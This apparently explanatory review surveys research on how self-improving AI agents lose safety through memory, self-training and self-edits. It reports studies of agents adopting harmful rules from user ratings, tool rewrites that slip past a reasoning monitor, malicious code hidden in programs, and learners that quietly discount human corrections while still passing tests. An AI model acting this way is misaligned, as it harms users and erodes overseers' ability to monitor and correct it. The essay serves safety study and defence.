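The improved workflow produced three answers to each request and combined them into one, which is a sensible way to write better programs. But the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which may also be the most dangerous one when the request is harmful. In one case, it chose a program with working malicious communications over one that only printed a simulation.

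User ratings can leave out just as much. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models a memory of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then asked them to handle a new case. In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took actions that had been well received before but harmed the user or the business. None of the models did so without the memory. One medical agent responded to a gunshot victim with reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the 40 case histories themselves, so the figures measure how readily models learn a bad lesson from experience, not how often ordinary experience contains one.

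The obvious countermeasure is to make safety part of the test for accepting an update, but the evidence so far mostly covers weaker versions of this. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced harmful choices in the four business settings from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%. The safety instructions in the table recovered only a small part of the lost refusals.

A warning worked better when agents were about to adopt outside software. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular programs, and the most careful model refused only 7.28% of the time when asked to turn them into tools. When told to assess each program's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, but nearly a third still got through. The researchers also recommend scanning every new tool for weaknesses and rechecking it before each reuse, but they did not test this.

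### Permitted changes that add up

An agent can become unsafe through many changes that each look acceptable. Shao and colleagues observed this in models that set themselves programming tasks and trained on their own solutions. They tested the models' safety every ten steps over 200 training steps and found that it gradually declined.

Safety declined even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful, so filtering the data would probably not have helped. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

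Memory can change an agent's behaviour suddenly rather than gradually. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and from that one success it adopted the rule that refunds bring good ratings. Monitoring only for a gradual decline would have given developers no warning.

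*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested how ordinary feedback can create this kind of rule. Its agents acted as personal assistants with access to 89 files of fictional information, including emails, calendars and bank records. In each of 48 task sequences, the agents first did everyday tasks and could save changes to their instructions, memory or tools. They then faced situations in which those changes might be unsafe. For example, feedback on one task might lead an agent to give fuller details every time, and it might later send someone access information they didn't need.

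The agents that had changed themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for unchanged agents. For the safety tests, Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which only the changed agent would fail. The changed agents failed 316 of 720 tests, while the unchanged agents failed none. Among all the tasks the search tried, the changed agents failed 32% (1,105 of 3,435) and the unchanged agents 24% (833). This smaller gap is a better guide to the size of the effect, although these tasks also came from a search for failures.

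One countermeasure is *rollback*, or returning to an earlier version. It only works if developers know how far back to go and what else the bad update affected. Deleting a contaminated memory does not delete the skills the agent built from it or fix a model trained on the agent's work. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend recording each update's source, the evidence for accepting it and everything that later depended on it.

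Researchers have also proposed a way to test whether a repair worked. They save a copy of the system, introduce a harmful influence and let the system update itself. They then remove the influence but keep the updates, and measure the harm that remains. After repairing the system, they let it keep learning to see whether the problem returns, which a good test score straight after a rollback would not show.

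*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes limited, reversible changes to an agent's safety instructions and skills, which people can inspect. The paper reports a better balance of safety and usefulness than existing methods. However, the method also improves the underlying model's behaviour, so the result does not isolate the effect of the reversible changes.

Rollback cannot undo what an agent has done in the world. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of self-improving robots, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object it has broken. The robot's gripper also wears down with every trial. If an automatic check wrongly counts a faulty grasp as a success, training can reinforce the fault, and the robot will repeat it on real objects. Rollback also can't retract private information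 that a software agent has sent to the wrong person. It is therefore a poor substitute for testing updates before use when an agent can take irreversible actions.

### An update that outdates the guard

Developers design a safeguard for the current system, and the next update may change something the safeguard relies on. An example is the monitor Das and colleagues tried on their agents, which checks a model's written reasoning for risks that the model has identified or created but not addressed. With the model Kimi K2.5, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

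The monitor's success depended heavily on what the agent changed. It stopped 90.0% of harmful outputs after edits to the agent's instructions and 88.9% after edits to its memory handling, but only 54.8% after edits to its tools. For example, one agent rewrote a tool to hide sensitive details only on request instead of by default. The model's reasoning can look harmless when it uses such a tool, because the harmful decision is now in the tool's code. Das and colleagues recommend checking outputs as well as the model's reasoning.

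A safeguard can also fail when an agent uses it in a new setting. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent created a tool to remove personal information such as names and phone numbers from customer records. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. In 25 further tests, agents built a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, they handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Some tools were flawed from the start, while others were sound but needed extra checks that the agent left out.

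A robot's guard can become outdated even if nobody edits the software. Luo and colleagues note that sensors drift out of calibration and that a repair to a robot's behaviour may stop working after its gripper is replaced. A constraint manifold has the same weakness because its guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot.

The most far-reaching updates change how the system makes or accepts later updates. Gong and colleagues give the example of an agent that revises its procedure for saving new skills and drops a security check. This has wider effects than saving one unsafe skill, because the agent then saves every later skill without that check. Safety tests written for the old procedure may not cover the kinds of changes that the new one produces.

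An update may also weaken the system's response to correction. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on agentic safety, imagine a learner that adjusts itself in response to both task rewards and human corrections, but gradually gives the corrections less weight. Its work remains good and it passes the usual tests, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. They propose testing for this by giving each updated system a set of corrections and measuring whether its behaviour changes beyond those examples. In a small artificial experiment, they found that corrections could lose much of their effect while visible performance hardly changed. They do not claim to have validated the idea on systems in use.

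These cases all support rechecking a safeguard's assumptions after every change. If the evaluator has changed too, developers need to separate its effect from the system's. Suppose the measured rate of unsafe actions falls from 10% to 6% after an update that also revised the evaluator, but the saved old version gets 5% when scored with the new evaluator. The update has then made the system slightly less safe, and the apparent improvement came from a more lenient evaluator. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping old versions and old tests for such comparisons, while adding new tests for failures that the old ones could miss. The support for rechecking after every update is still mostly reasoning and examples of what goes wrong without it.

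Rechecking also takes time. Zhang and colleagues ran their hyperagents in isolated environments with no general internet access and strict limits on computing resources. They withheld the final test tasks and recorded every prompt, edit and result. They consider these experiments safe, but expect that self-improving systems could eventually change much faster than people can inspect them. As such systems become more capable, they write, the safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible". Developers who check every change would then have to slow the system down, giving up some of the rapid progress that makes self-improvement attractive.
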